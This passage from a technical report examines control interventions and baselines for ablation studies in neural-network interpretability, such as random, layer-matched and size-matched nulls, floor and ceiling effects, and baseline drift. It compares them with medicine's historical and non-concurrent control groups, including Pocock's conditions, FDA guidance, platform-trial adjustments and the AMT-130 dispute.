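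Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, provide separate evidence that opposition between components is normal. They compared the vectors that neighbouring layers write into the residual stream in intact models. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated directions and −1 exact opposites). The correction grew roughly in proportion to what the earlier layer had written. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the counterweights in that model.

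Neither result shows that all self-repair is released opposition. Apart from the GPT-2 test, Ahmad and colleagues studied one true-or-false task and measured the answer at a single token. They also selected components whose weights strongly raise or lower words such as "true", "false" and "lie". The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is therefore weak evidence about components in general, and a backup whose weights don't strongly affect such words would not have been selected. They acknowledge that a component that the core barely influenced in the intact run, and that became active only after an ablation, would be a real switch, and that their results don't rule one out. The paper appeared in October 2026, and there seem to be no independent tests of the law so far.

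## Control interventions run in the same experiment

Choosing a replacement rule settles what goes into the network, but not whether the resulting damage is unusual. Suppose that replacing three attention heads lowers a model's accuracy by 10 points. That looks like a finding until the researcher replaces three other heads in the same way and accuracy falls by 9. Researchers therefore run further interventions and tests beside the main one, each aimed at a different false explanation:

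| Control | What the researcher does | False explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Random null | Ablates equally many components chosen at random | Ablating anything would do this much damage |
| Layer-matched null | Picks the random components from the same layers | These layers are fragile, whichever components are involved |
| Size-matched null | Disturbs the same component by the same amount in an arbitrary direction | Any disturbance of this size at this point would do it |
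| Positive control | Ablates something known to matter | No damage appeared because the test can't detect damage |
| Off-target task | Measures the same ablation on an unrelated task | The ablation harms the network in general |
| Held-out evaluation | Selects components on some prompts and tests them on others | The components stood out by luck |

The size-matched null is the closest of these to medicine's sham operation.

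### Five heads in GPT-2 small

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) applied several of these controls to the question of which heads GPT-2 small needs to copy a word. Each prompt lists four common words and repeats the first three, as in "river chair music apple. river chair music", and the model should continue with "apple". Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn and measured how far the log-probability of the right word fell.

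Where the zeros were placed made a large difference. An attention layer in GPT-2 small computes 64 numbers for each of its 12 heads, joins them into a list of 768, and multiplies the list by a matrix that mixes the heads together. Researchers overwrite these values with a hook, which is code that intercepts them during a run. While auditing an existing program, Huang found a hook that zeroed 64 numbers after the mixing instead of before it.

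An example with two heads shows why this fails. Suppose the heads output $p$ and $q$, and the matrix turns these into $p + q$ and $p - q$. Zeroing the first head before the mixing leaves $q$ and $-q$, as intended. Zeroing the first number after the mixing leaves 0 and $p - q$, which removes only part of each head's contribution. In GPT-2 small, the scores from the two hooks had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

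Comparing against random heads probably wouldn't have exposed the misplaced hook. A researcher would have used the same hook on those heads, and the most damaging slices would still have done more damage than the average slice. Huang guarded against this error by testing, before the experiment, that the correct hook zeroes only the chosen head's numbers and that removing it restores the original output.

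With the hook in the right place, Huang selected the five most damaging heads on 100 prompts and measured their effects on another 100. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two sets had a correlation of 0.974, so luck played little part in the selection. On the held-out prompts, zeroing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms), which multiplies the word's probability by about 0.66. The average drop was 0.029 nats for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 layer-matched sets, and none of these sets reached 0.412.

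Huang had weaker evidence that the heads were specific to copying. On simple addition problems, ablating the same five heads worsened performance by about 0.273 nats, two-thirds as much as on copying. The difference of 0.139 was larger than the random sets' average of 0.011, but about 8% of the random sets had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). In a larger run, which Huang had committed to reporting regardless of the result, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). Five heads in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, passed the same test with a difference of 0.492 (p = 0.001).

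Addition was also a poor choice of off-target task, because GPT-2 small can't add. It typically gives the right sum a probability of about 1 in 1,700, so lowering that probability further doesn't necessarily damage any skill.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, got a cleaner result from a model with 51 million parameters, trained partly to recall a code word from earlier in a text. Zeroing four chosen heads in its first layer cut recall from 84% to 15%, while zeroing four others in that layer left it at 85%. The loss on ordinary text rose from 1.71 to 1.82 with the chosen heads zeroed and to 1.80 with the others zeroed, so the two ablations differed substantially only in their effect on recall. Zeroing all 16 heads in the layer lowered recall only slightly further, to 13%, so the four chosen heads accounted for nearly everything the layer contributed to the task.

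### Floors and ceilings

GPT-2 small got none of Huang's 200 sums right, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy (a floor effect). A researcher who measured only accuracy would have found every head irrelevant to addition and could have taken this as proof that the copying heads were specific to copying.

Copying had the opposite problem, a ceiling effect, because the intact model was right 99.5% of the time. An ablation could lower the probability of the right word from 0.9 to 0.6 on every prompt without changing accuracy, since the word would still rank first. Huang used log-probability because it can change in both situations.

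Ceiling effects can also make a working intervention appear to fail. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, swapped internal states between paired requests to Llama-3.1-8B and measured the change in its tendency to refuse. The changes were erratic in direction, but the model already refused 83% to 100% of the requests, so the measure had almost no room to change. The same swap consistently changed the model's moral judgements, which showed that the intervention worked.

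In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for components that respond to how story-like a text is. They left GPT-2 small out of their benchmark tests because it scored near chance, so ablation had little room to lower its score. They tested two larger models on story completion and on an off-target task, elementary science questions. Ablating the story features harmed story completion more than ablating random features did, without comparable harm to the science answers.

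### Disturbances of equal size

Random nulls disturb other parts of the network, which may be less sensitive to disturbance than the part under study. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* avoids this problem by disturbing the part under study itself. It examines image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the patches of an image in sequence.

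Replacing a block's output with its mean amounts to adding a vector to the residual stream, and the null control adds the same vector with its entries shuffled. If the ablation adds (3, −1, 0, 2), the null might add (0, 2, 3, −1). The shuffled vector has the same norm but no relation to what the block computed. The study averaged ten shuffles per block over 50,000 images. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, for four blocks.

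| Model and block | Mean ablation | Shuffled null |
|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T, L2B4 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| MambaVision-T, L3B3 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| DeiT-Small, layer 1 | 9.66 | 5.44 |
| DeiT-Small, layer 0 | 1.36 | 10.11 |

Ablating L2B4 did more damage than ablating any other block in MambaVision-T, so a standard analysis would call it the most important block. But its null control did slightly more damage. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the ablations and their nulls differed by only 0.016 points, and L3B3 was the only block whose ablation did significantly more damage than its null. The method can detect a difference, because in DeiT-Small, which has only attention layers, ablating layer 1 did 4.2 points more damage than its null.

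A null can be flawed too. In layer 0 of DeiT-Small, shuffling did seven times as much damage as the ablation, possibly because it moved large values into channels that normally carry small ones. In MambaVision-T, a gentler null, which flips the signs of randomly chosen values and leaves their sizes in place, gave the same overall result as shuffling.

Mean ablation deletes a block's information about the image, while the shuffled null keeps the block's output and adds noise to it. The equal damage therefore means that losing the information does no more harm than adding noise of the same size. That is a good reason not to rank these blocks by ablation damage, but it doesn't show that the network ignores what they compute. In fact, ablating all six attention blocks together caused a 20.6-point drop, about seven times the sum of their separate effects. Shuffled disturbances to all six caused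 a 7.8-point drop, even with the same shuffle applied to every block in a stage to keep the disturbances aligned.

Reblitz-Richardson used size-matched controls for steering (adding a fixed vector to a model's internal state). In an earlier experiment, steering Llama-3.1-8B along a direction associated with harmfulness had flipped 23% of its replies between complying and refusing. A later test compared this direction with 20 random directions of the same length. The harmfulness direction flipped no replies, while the 95th percentile of the random directions' flip rates was 61% at one steering strength and 83% at another. Counting flips therefore revealed little about harmfulness, although only the harmfulness direction consistently pushed the model's answers towards the safe side.

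Size also matters when comparing layers. Reblitz-Richardson previously reported that early and late layers differed 7- to 15-fold in their sensitivity to noise. Correcting for the size of each layer's normal activity reduced the difference to about twofold.

### Passing the nulls and failing the ablation

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests features that sparse autoencoders extracted from two layers of each of two Pythia language models. Researchers often interpret a feature by its enrichment, which is how much more common a particular next token is when the feature is active than in text generally. A feature passed if its enrichment was above 4. The paper also tested 16 null features, such as random directions. All of them failed, but they were easy to reject because none scored above 1.2.

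The paper then took the 150 most enriched features at each layer and subtracted each one's contribution from the residual stream. A feature passed if this harmed the prediction of its own token significantly more than the prediction of other tokens. Of the 405 features with enough data and suitable controls, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features that were active about as often and as strongly. Enrichment is therefore informative, but more than half of the 405 features failed the ablation test after passing an earlier test that rejected every null.

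Those failures could mean the ablation test was too insensitive. As a positive control, the paper instead removed the direction in the network's state estimated to increase the chosen token's logit the most. Removing it should harm the prediction. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these removals. In layer 8 of the larger Pythia-410M, it detected 7%, and 93% of the removals harmed other tokens more than the chosen one.

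Yet 42% of the ordinary features passed the same test at that layer, so the test must have been able to detect effects there. The direction was probably a bad positive control at that layer. The evidence from Pythia-160M is easier to interpret because the positive control worked, and still only 40% of the features passed. Some of the other 60% may matter in a way that this ablation misses. Many features that had failed the ablation test had the expected effect when activated where they were normally inactive. Over all four layers, 30% of the features failed both tests.

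Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of a direction lies within a small subspace associated with moral concepts, at the token just before OLMo-3-7B answers. Directions for moral concepts were the positive control and should have scored high, but they scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). A low score for another direction at that token therefore couldn't show that the direction was unrelated to morality.

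The null was the problem in Qwen2.5-7B, where a single coordinate of the model's internal state accounts for 59% of the variance. Random directions drawn to resemble the model's activity therefore nearly all point the same way. The null's 95th percentile was 0.92 out of a possible 1, which left almost no room for a real effect to score higher. These are geometric measurements, not ablations, and Reblitz-Richardson saw each failure in only one or two of four models. Still, ablation studies need the same precaution of confirming that a test can detect a component that matters before concluding that another doesn't.

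### How far nulls vary

A random baseline quoted from an earlier paper is a historical control. It saves effort, but it can mislead because null effects vary considerably between experiments.

Control interventions can give very different results within one model. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) examines attention heads that supposedly direct a vision-language model to the relevant part of an image. In one test, Kadir and Sonntag forced sets of 100 heads to attend to one quarter of a picture and scored how far the answer followed. The 12 selected sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17, while single random sets from the same layers scored between −0.34 and 0.84. Two earlier papers on such heads had each compared their selection with only one random set, so the same heads could have looked effective or ineffective depending on which set was drawn.

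In another test, Kadir and Sonntag blocked the heads' access to the image entirely. The effects of 250 random sets were close to zero, and those of the two best selected sets were 17 and 19 standard deviations higher. One random set would have been enough, but they had to draw many to know that.

The result of comparing an ablation with a shuffled null can also depend on the number of shuffles. In the first block of Swin-T, an image model, the ablation looked 1.65 points worse than its null with one shuffle, but only 0.32 points worse with ten.

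Nulls also differ between models. Kadir and Sonntag repeated the blocking test on five more models, with one random set for each selected set. The random sets lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.070 to 0.097 in Gemma-4-E4B and by 0.004 to 0.043 in the other four. In InternVL3.5-14B, the selected sets lowered it by 0.071 to 0.133, while the random sets lowered it by at most 0.033. Some of those selected sets would have looked no better than random if compared with Gemma's null.

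Even retraining the same architecture can change the null. Xu trained the code-word model from six random starting points. In one of the resulting models, zeroing all 32 heads in the last two layers lowered recall only from 84% to 83%. In another, zeroing four heads in those layers lowered it from 53% to 27%.

The same heads can also behave differently at different stages of training. Early in training, zeroing Xu's four first-layer control heads had almost no effect on a harder version of the task (the score was 94% with and without them), but later in training it raised the score from 22% to 34%. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges that retrained versions and intermediate checkpoints aren't publicly available for most models, so nobody can say how typical these differences are.

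A change in the inputs can have a similar effect. When the MambaVision study enlarged its images from 224 to 384 pixels and recomputed the mean outputs, the ablations did 0.23 points more damage than their nulls on average. With the stored means from the smaller images, the difference disappeared (−0.005 points), because the outdated means disturbed both the ablations and the nulls.

Hardware can affect the results of an intervention that involves fitting. Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 experiment with the same code on a different GPU, and several of their detector's accuracy scores changed by up to 0.21, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Huang's ablations involved no fitting and gave exactly the same results when repeated. A stored null therefore seems safe to reuse if the weights, prompts, code and intervention are all identical.

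None of these studies was designed to measure how often a null borrowed from another experiment would reverse a published conclusion. But running a new null takes so little extra work that the case for it doesn't need much evidence. A concurrent control group in medicine requires more patients, whereas a shuffled null requires one more run of the network per shuffle. Huang's 2,000 random and layer-matched sets required no further runs, because Huang had already measured every head and only had to average different groups of five.

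### Faults that a null intervention shares

A null intervention uses the same replacement rule as the main ablation, so it can't show that the rule distorts one component's score. Suppose component A outputs 9 or 11, like the one in the offset network, while most other components output −1 or 1 and carry just as much information about the prompt. If later layers only add up the outputs, zeroing A gives an error of 101, while random ablations average about 1, so A will look a hundred times as important as a typical component. Ablating more random components would only make this false conclusion look more certain. Mean ablation would give A the same score as those other components.

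A size-matched null doesn't solve this either. If later layers rely on A's constant of 10, zeroing A removes the constant, while a shuffled disturbance of the same size leaves it in place and adds noise. The ablation would then do more damage than its null, and the difference would look like evidence that A's information about the prompt matters. The MambaVision study avoids this problem because it replaces outputs with their means.

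Random nulls don't help with redundancy, which makes components look less important than they are, rather than more. When Xu zeroed the four recall heads one at a time, the losses added up to 37 percentage points, but zeroing them together caused a loss of 69 points. Comparing each head individually with random heads would have missed much of their joint role.

The random patches in the register-token study had the weakness that A illustrates, and Huang's main result may have it too. Ablating the five heads had a much larger effect than ablating any random set, but Huang used only zero ablation and acknowledges that mean or resample ablation would be a natural check. If those heads have larger average outputs than the rest, some of the 0.412 nats came from removing those averages. Repeating the ablations of the five heads and the random sets with means from general text would show how much.

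## When medicine accepts non-concurrent controls, and whether networks meet the conditions

Recruiting new control patients is expensive, and some diseases are so rare that investigators can't find enough patients for both a treatment group and a control group. Medicine therefore has rules for using control data from another time or place. Checking whether networks meet the same conditions is one way to test how far the comparison with medicine holds.

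### Pocock's conditions

In 1976 Pocock proposed combining historical controls with a smaller randomised control group. Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues (2023), in *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, describe his paper as seminal. He would accept historical patients only if they:

1. received the same precisely defined treatment as the present controls
2. came from a recent study with the same entry requirements
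3. had their outcomes assessed in the same way
4. resembled the present patients in the characteristics that matter for the outcome
5. came from the same organisation, with largely the same investigators
6. gave no other reason to expect a different result

Even these conditions don't guarantee agreement, as Pocock's own 19 pairs of consecutive trials showed. His method therefore allows for drift, a real difference between the old and new control groups. If $v$ is the variance of one patient's outcome, $n$ the number of historical patients and $\sigma$ the typical size of the drift, the historical average has a variance of

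$$\frac{v}{n} + \sigma^2$$

as an estimate of the present control rate. More historical patients reduce the first term but not the second. Suppose 40% of control patients respond to treatment, so $v$ is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and $\sigma$ is 10 percentage points. However many historical patients there are, the variance never falls below 0.01, which 24 present-day control patients would also achieve. Ten points is a realistic figure, given how often Diehl and Perry's matched groups differed by more than that.

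### What regulators accept

The international guideline ICH E10 sorts control groups into five types. In four of them, researchers follow the control patients alongside the treated ones and give the controls a placebo, no treatment, a different dose of the same drug or another active treatment. E10 advises using the fifth type, the external control, only when the treatment has a dramatic effect, the disease has a highly predictable course and the outcome is objective.

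Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues also separate the time of a control group from its source:

| | Same period as the new treatment | Another period |
|---|---|---|
| **Same trial** | Concurrent control | Non-concurrent control |
| **Outside the trial** | Concurrent external control | Historical control |

In a review of 37 American and European guidelines that discussed non-concurrent or external controls, 12 guidelines accepted them for rare diseases, 12 accepted them for specific conditions, and 30 warned that the groups might not be comparable.

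FDA still labels its February 2023 guidance on externally controlled trials a draft. According to AgencyIQ's *Regulators, stakeholders weigh in on external controls for oncology trials*, the draft calls for deciding case by case whether to use an external control, based on how much the disease varies between patients, the earlier evidence on the drug, how investigators measure the outcome, and whether they want to show that the drug is better than the alternative or only that it is no worse.

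The agency has since published two more drafts. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) covers ways to borrow old data. Its criteria for relevant data, which overlap heavily with Pocock's, include similar patients, outcomes and measurements, recent data, and no important changes in other care. The draft adds that investigators should fix their rules for choosing sources before they search for them, so that they can't pick the most favourable studies.

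The other draft, FDA's *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026), is a June revision of an earlier draft. PharmTech (2026) reports that FDA wants platform trials to base their main comparisons on concurrent controls. Non-concurrent controls may add precision, but changes in standard care can bias the result.

### Platform trials and changes over time

A platform trial tests several drugs against one shared control group, and new drugs can join while the trial is running. Control patients who enrolled before a drug joined are non-concurrent controls for that drug. They belong to the same trial and follow the same protocol, so they meet most of Pocock's conditions, but nobody could have assigned them to the new drug.

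Suppose drug A is in the trial from the start and drug B joins for the later period. Other care improves in between, and these invented percentages of patients respond:

| | Early period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 30% | 40% |
| Drug A | 50% | 60% |
| Drug B | – | 40% |

Drug B has no effect, since its patients do as well as the concurrent controls. But if the two periods have equal numbers of control patients and the investigators pool them, the control rate becomes 35% and drug B appears to add 5 percentage points.

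Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2022), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, analyse a regression that adjusts for the period. Write $C_1$ and $C_2$ for the control results in the two periods and $A_1$ and $A_2$ for drug A's. The regression estimates the later control result as

$$\tilde{C}_2 = (1-\varrho)\,C_2 + \varrho\left[C_1 + (A_2 - A_1)\right]$$

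It measures how much drug A's results improved between the periods and adds that improvement to the early controls' results. The weight $\varrho$ depends on the group sizes, and is 0.25 if the control and drug A groups are all the same size. Here the adjustment raises the early controls from 30% to 40%, so the estimate is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 40 = 40%, and drug B's apparent gain disappears. Including the early patients still lowers the estimate's variance by 25% compared with using the later controls alone.

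This works for both gradual and sudden trends, but only if the trend is the same in every group. Suppose better nursing helps untreated patients but not those on drug A, whose rate stays at 50%. The early controls get no correction, the estimate is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 30 = 37.5%, and drug B appears to add 2.5 points. Investigators could let drug A have its own trend, but then they couldn't measure the trend in the controls between the two periods, and the early patients would drop out of the estimate.

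The trend must also be equal on the scale that the regression uses. For outcomes such as response or no response, that scale is usually the odds, the number of patients who respond for each one who doesn't. If drug A's response rate rises from 80% to 90%, it gains the same 10 points as the controls, but its odds rise from 4 to 9. Multiplying the early controls' odds by 9/4 raises their response rate from 30% to 49% instead of 40%, which makes drug B look harmful.

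Trends can also come from the trial itself. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues note that in depression trials, patients on placebo may improve more when a promising new drug joins the platform, because they expect more from taking part.

### Borrowing old data

Investigators can also give earlier control patients less weight than new ones. In a Bayesian analysis, they combine the trial's data with a prior, a probability distribution that represents what they knew beforehand. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) explains that for outcomes such as response or no response, a prior can act like a number of extra patients, known as its effective sample size. If 30 of 100 earlier control patients responded, a prior that gives them full weight adds 100 patients and 30 responses to the new control group.

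A power prior reduces the weight of the old data by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.5, 100 old patients with 30 responses count as 50 patients with 15 responses. If 40 of 100 concurrent controls respond, the estimated response rate is 55/150, or 36.7%. The old data keep the same weight however much the response rates of the two groups differ.

Dynamic borrowing reduces the weight of old data that differ from the new. A simple version is test-then-pool, in which investigators test whether the control groups differ significantly and pool them if they don't. The test often misses real drift. With 100 patients in each group, response rates of 30% and 40% give a P-value of about 0.14, so the investigators would pool the groups and keep the full 5-point error.

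FDA also describes mixture priors, which combine the old data with a vague prior. Suppose investigators put 50% of the weight on the old data, in which 30 of 100 controls responded, and 50% on a vague prior under which every response rate is equally likely. Then 40 of 100 present controls respond. This result had a probability of 1.8% under the old data and 1.0% under the vague prior, so the weight on the old data becomes 1.8/(1.8 + 1.0), or about 65%. The table covers three possible results. Its last two columns give the apparent benefit of a useless drug whose patients respond at the same rate as the present controls.

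| Present controls who respond | Weight on old data | Estimated control rate | Apparent benefit, mixture | Apparent benefit, full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 86% | 30.1% | −0.1 points | 0 points |
| 40 of 100 | 65% | 36.8% | 3.2 points | 5 points |
| 50 of 100 | 7% | 49.3% | 0.7 points | 10 points |

With a 20-point disagreement, the analysis gives the old data almost no weight, but a 10-point disagreement is small enough to look like chance. Dynamic borrowing therefore protects well against large drift and less well against moderate drift. According to the agency's draft, investigators often use dynamic methods because borrowing less from conflicting data reduces bias, though choosing the initial weights is difficult.

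The agency also considers borrowing a randomised comparison safer than borrowing a control group alone. The main trial of Rebyota, a treatment to prevent repeat infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*, borrowed data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product. If both groups in the earlier trial were healthier than the patients in the new one, much of that difference would cancel out when investigators subtracted one group's results from the other's.

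### The dispute over AMT-130

A recent dispute shows how much can depend on an external control. AMT-130 is a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disease that no approved drug slows. Surgeons inject it into the brain once. Some patients in the early trials had sham surgery instead, but many could receive the therapy after a year, so the trials have no long-term sham group. The manufacturer, uniQure, compared the treated patients with similar people in Enroll-HD, an observational study. In September 2025 the company reported that the disease had progressed 75% more slowly in the treated patients than in the comparison group over three years.

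FDA told the company in November 2025 that it no longer accepted the study as primary evidence, according to BioSpace's *FDA Official Fires Back at UniQure, Doubles Down on Sham-Controlled Trial*. In a letter reproduced in the Huntington's Disease Association's *UniQure has released an announcement about their progress with the FDA* (2026), the company says the agency recommended a randomised trial with sham surgery. A senior official then told reporters that FDA had never agreed to "this distorted comparison". Bloomberg's *UniQure Huntington Drug a Failed Product, FDA Official Says* (2026) reports that the official also dismissed the therapy.

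Part of the argument was about what the control patients had received. Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA rejects uniQure Huntington's gene therapy AMT-130, demands randomised trial* reports the official's objection that people in an observational study have no placebo effect, because they don't believe they may have been treated. Earlier that week, uniQure's chief medical officer had told investors that a sham operation would be hard to justify, since it could involve up to 12 hours of anaesthesia and a shallow hole in the skull. The official replied that one to three nicks in the scalp would be enough for the sham operation.

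In June 2026 the agency reversed its position and agreed that the three-year data, unchanged since March, could support an application for accelerated approval. The agency's leadership had changed in that time, and *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA* (Bell, 2026) links the reversal to the departures of Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad.

uniQure (2026) published four-year results for 12 high-dose patients in September. It compared them with an updated set of Enroll-HD patients and, in an analysis it added afterwards, with the previous set. One scale covers thinking, movement and daily life, and the other covers daily activities only.

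| Control group | Slowing, combined scale | P-value | Slowing, daily activities | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated Enroll-HD data | 44% | 0.144 | 61% | 0.008 |
| Previous Enroll-HD data | 54% | 0.041 | 68% | 0.001 |

The result for the same 12 patients on the combined scale was significant against one control group but not against the other. The patients had declined by 0.90 points on that scale, and the updated controls by 1.61. If the patients' figure was the same in both analyses, the previous controls must have declined by about 1.9 points. Bell (2026), in *UniQure tumbles with latest data for Huntington's gene therapy*, reports that the company lost about a billion dollars in market value that day.

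uniQure believes that the updated controls make the therapy look worse than it is. By four years, 53% of their data were missing, and the people who had left the study had been declining faster than those who stayed. Its figures fit this explanation. The controls had declined by 1.39 points after three years, or 0.46 a year, but by only another 0.22 in the fourth year, although Huntington's disease doesn't normally slow down. Still, the company looked for a reason to prefer the older controls after the new ones had given a disappointing result. The older data may also have had many gaps. HDBuzz's *AMT-130 at Four Years*, from a news site written by scientists, advises caution about the 44% because so few patients have reached four years.

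The FDA plans to decide on AMT-130 by 1 May 2027. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* describes a larger trial in preparation, in which a third of about 200 patients will receive standard care. This concurrent control group should address the problems with the Enroll-HD comparison, but not the objection about placebo effects, because patients on standard care will presumably know that they haven't had brain surgery.

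### Pocock's conditions applied to a network

Nobody appears to have published a point-by-point comparison of clinical control groups with ablation baselines. The five judgements in the rest of this section are this report's own reasoning from the evidence in both fields, not established results.

Pocock's conditions translate fairly easily into conditions for reusing a stored mean or a stored null:

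| Condition for historical patients | Counterpart for a stored baseline |
|---|---|
| Same treatment | Same replacement rule, applied at the same point in the network |
| Recent study, same entry requirements | Same prompt template and same rules for excluding prompts |
| Same assessment of outcomes | Same metric |
| Similar patients | Reference prompts with the same mix of lengths, topics and answers |
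| Same organisation and investigators | Same weights, code and numerical precision |
| No other reason to expect a difference | Recomputed values match the stored ones |

The last row shows a major difference between the fields. Doctors can't rerun a control group from 1990, so they have to judge whether it is still valid. An interpretability researcher who has kept the model and the prompts can recompute the baseline instead.

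### The intact run as a control

The first judgement is that the intact run is a better control than any trial has. Several of the arguments about AMT-130 couldn't arise when comparing an intact run with an ablated one, because there is no placebo effect or dropout, and no one has to find another network that resembles the ablated one.

Medicine's closest equivalent to running the same network with and without an ablation is the crossover trial, where each patient takes both treatments in turn. But the disease may change between the two periods, or the first treatment may still have an effect during the second. Networks avoid both problems because processing a prompt doesn't change the weights, so each run starts from the same ones.

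The control is less exact when the model generates a long answer. If the model samples each word, two intact runs can differ by chance. Even without sampling, the intact and ablated runs process different texts once their answers diverge. The comparison still measures the ablation's total effect on the answer, but it no longer isolates the component's effect on each later word.

### Drift when nothing ages

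The second judgement is that a baseline drifts because of changes to the model version, prompt template or numerical precision, not because time passes.

The evidence so far supports this. Stored means worked well in the register study, and they gave misleading results in the MambaVision study only after the image size changed.

Changes in numerical precision are easier to overlook. Many models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the representable numbers near 10 are about 0.06 apart. If a component outputs 10.01 on one kind of prompt and 10.02 on another in a more precise format, it would output 10 on both in bfloat16. A mean stored before the model was converted to bfloat16 would therefore differ from the component's current mean output, though usually by very little.

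Researchers could correct an outdated mean the way platform trials correct early controls only if all components' means shifted equally, because they would be measuring how much other components' means have shifted and adding that amount to the outdated one. There is no reason to expect further training to change all components equally, and Xu's retrained models responded very differently to similar ablations.

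There is also little reason to reuse an old mean when a researcher can compute a new one. Optimal ablation is the main exception, because fitting its constants takes much longer. A researcher could reasonably start a new fit from the old constants, much as a new trial can start from a prior, as long as the fitting continues until the old values no longer influence the result.

### Who is in the reference set

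The third judgement is that a stored mean, like historical data, depends on what the reference set contains. A mean over name-completion prompts and a mean over general text remove different information, just as two series of past patients can give different survival rates. uniQure had this problem when its comparison group changed between two versions of the same database.

Researchers often keep only the prompts that a model answers correctly, which can introduce selection bias into a reference set unnoticed. Suppose a component outputs 12 when the model is right and 4 when it is wrong, and the model is right on 80% of prompts. The component's mean output is 10.4 over all prompts but 12 over the correct ones. On a correct prompt, replacing its output with 10.4 changes it by 1.6, while replacing it with 12 changes nothing and makes the component look irrelevant. The people who stayed in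 Enroll-HD for four years may have been a selected group in the same way.

Recomputing the mean on the same day doesn't help if the prompts are unsuitable. The new mean then resembles a concurrent external control, such as patients treated this year in a different kind of hospital. For networks, the source of the baseline matters a great deal, while its timing matters only if something in the experiment has changed.

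### What the control group receives

The fourth judgement limits the comparison with medicine the most. Choosing among zero, mean and resample ablation is more like choosing what control patients receive than choosing when they are treated. A researcher can try all three replacements in one experiment, on the same prompts and the same model, and still get different results. When Parodi and colleagues replaced the registers with zeros, the damage was misleading even though the comparison was concurrent.

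Medicine's evidence about historical controls therefore doesn't show which of these rules is best. Evidence about the differences between placebos, sham operations and no treatment is more relevant, as in the argument over whether people in an observational study are a fair comparison for patients who have had brain surgery.

Even that correspondence is approximate, because doctors usually have a placebo they can assume is inactive, whereas no replacement value is known to be inactive in a network. Networks also have no counterpart to a no-treatment control, since later layers always receive some value.

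The randomised withdrawal trial, which E10 also describes, may be a closer match. Patients who are all already taking the drug are randomly assigned to continue it or switch to a placebo. If those who stop get worse, the drug may have been helping them, or their bodies may have adapted to it and be reacting to its sudden absence. During training, later layers adapt to a component's average output, so zero ablation can cause extra damage by removing that average. Mean ablation usually avoids most of this extra damage.

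### The direction of the error

The fifth judgement is about the direction of the error. Historical controls tend to favour the new treatment. A harsh replacement, one that causes a lot of spoofing, overstates a component's importance in a necessity test but understates a circuit's performance in a sufficiency test.

In an invented example, the intact network has a logit difference of 4, and a researcher runs both tests with a mild and a harsh replacement rule.

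| | Mild replacement | Harsh replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference with one component replaced | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Importance of that component | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Logit difference with everything outside the circuit replaced | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Faithfulness of the circuit | 80% | 25% |

In medicine, a bad control group usually favours the treatment under study, but this pattern applies to only one of the two ablation tests. In the necessity test, the harsh rule acts like a poor historical control, because it makes the comparison group do worse and the component look better. The sufficiency test has no close equivalent in ordinary trials. It would be like testing a drug in patients after stopping all their other care. If stopping that care makes them ill, the drug will seem weak, and the more abruptly doctors stop the care, the weaker the drug will seem.

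Both patterns have exceptions. Deeks and colleagues found that the direction of bias depended on how the patients had changed, and uniQure argues that its updated controls hide part of a benefit. In networks, self-repair can make a component look less important under any rule. Zeros can also raise a circuit's score, for example when the last rescaling step amplifies the circuit's output. A researcher can't assume that zeros are the strict choice in a sufficiency test just because they do the most damage in a necessity test.

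## A default procedure

Medicine has an international guideline for choosing control groups, but interpretability has no equivalent for ablation baselines. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still called for agreed evaluation protocols and reporting practices. One benchmark and a handful of proposals cover parts of the problem.

### What existing standards require

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) comes closest to a standard. It scores every circuit with counterfactual ablation and pairs each prompt with a fixed donor, a second prompt that supplies the replacement values. For example, a name-completion prompt about Nick and John ends with "Nick offered a nail to", and in its donor Bob offers the nail. A circuit scores well if the network still favours "John" when everything outside the circuit takes its values from the donor. Mueller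 and colleagues fixed the pairs because they think the donor largely defines the task. They also score random circuits for comparison and keep a private test set with names and objects that the public prompts don't contain. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes eight circuit-finding methods from three teams that competed under these rules.

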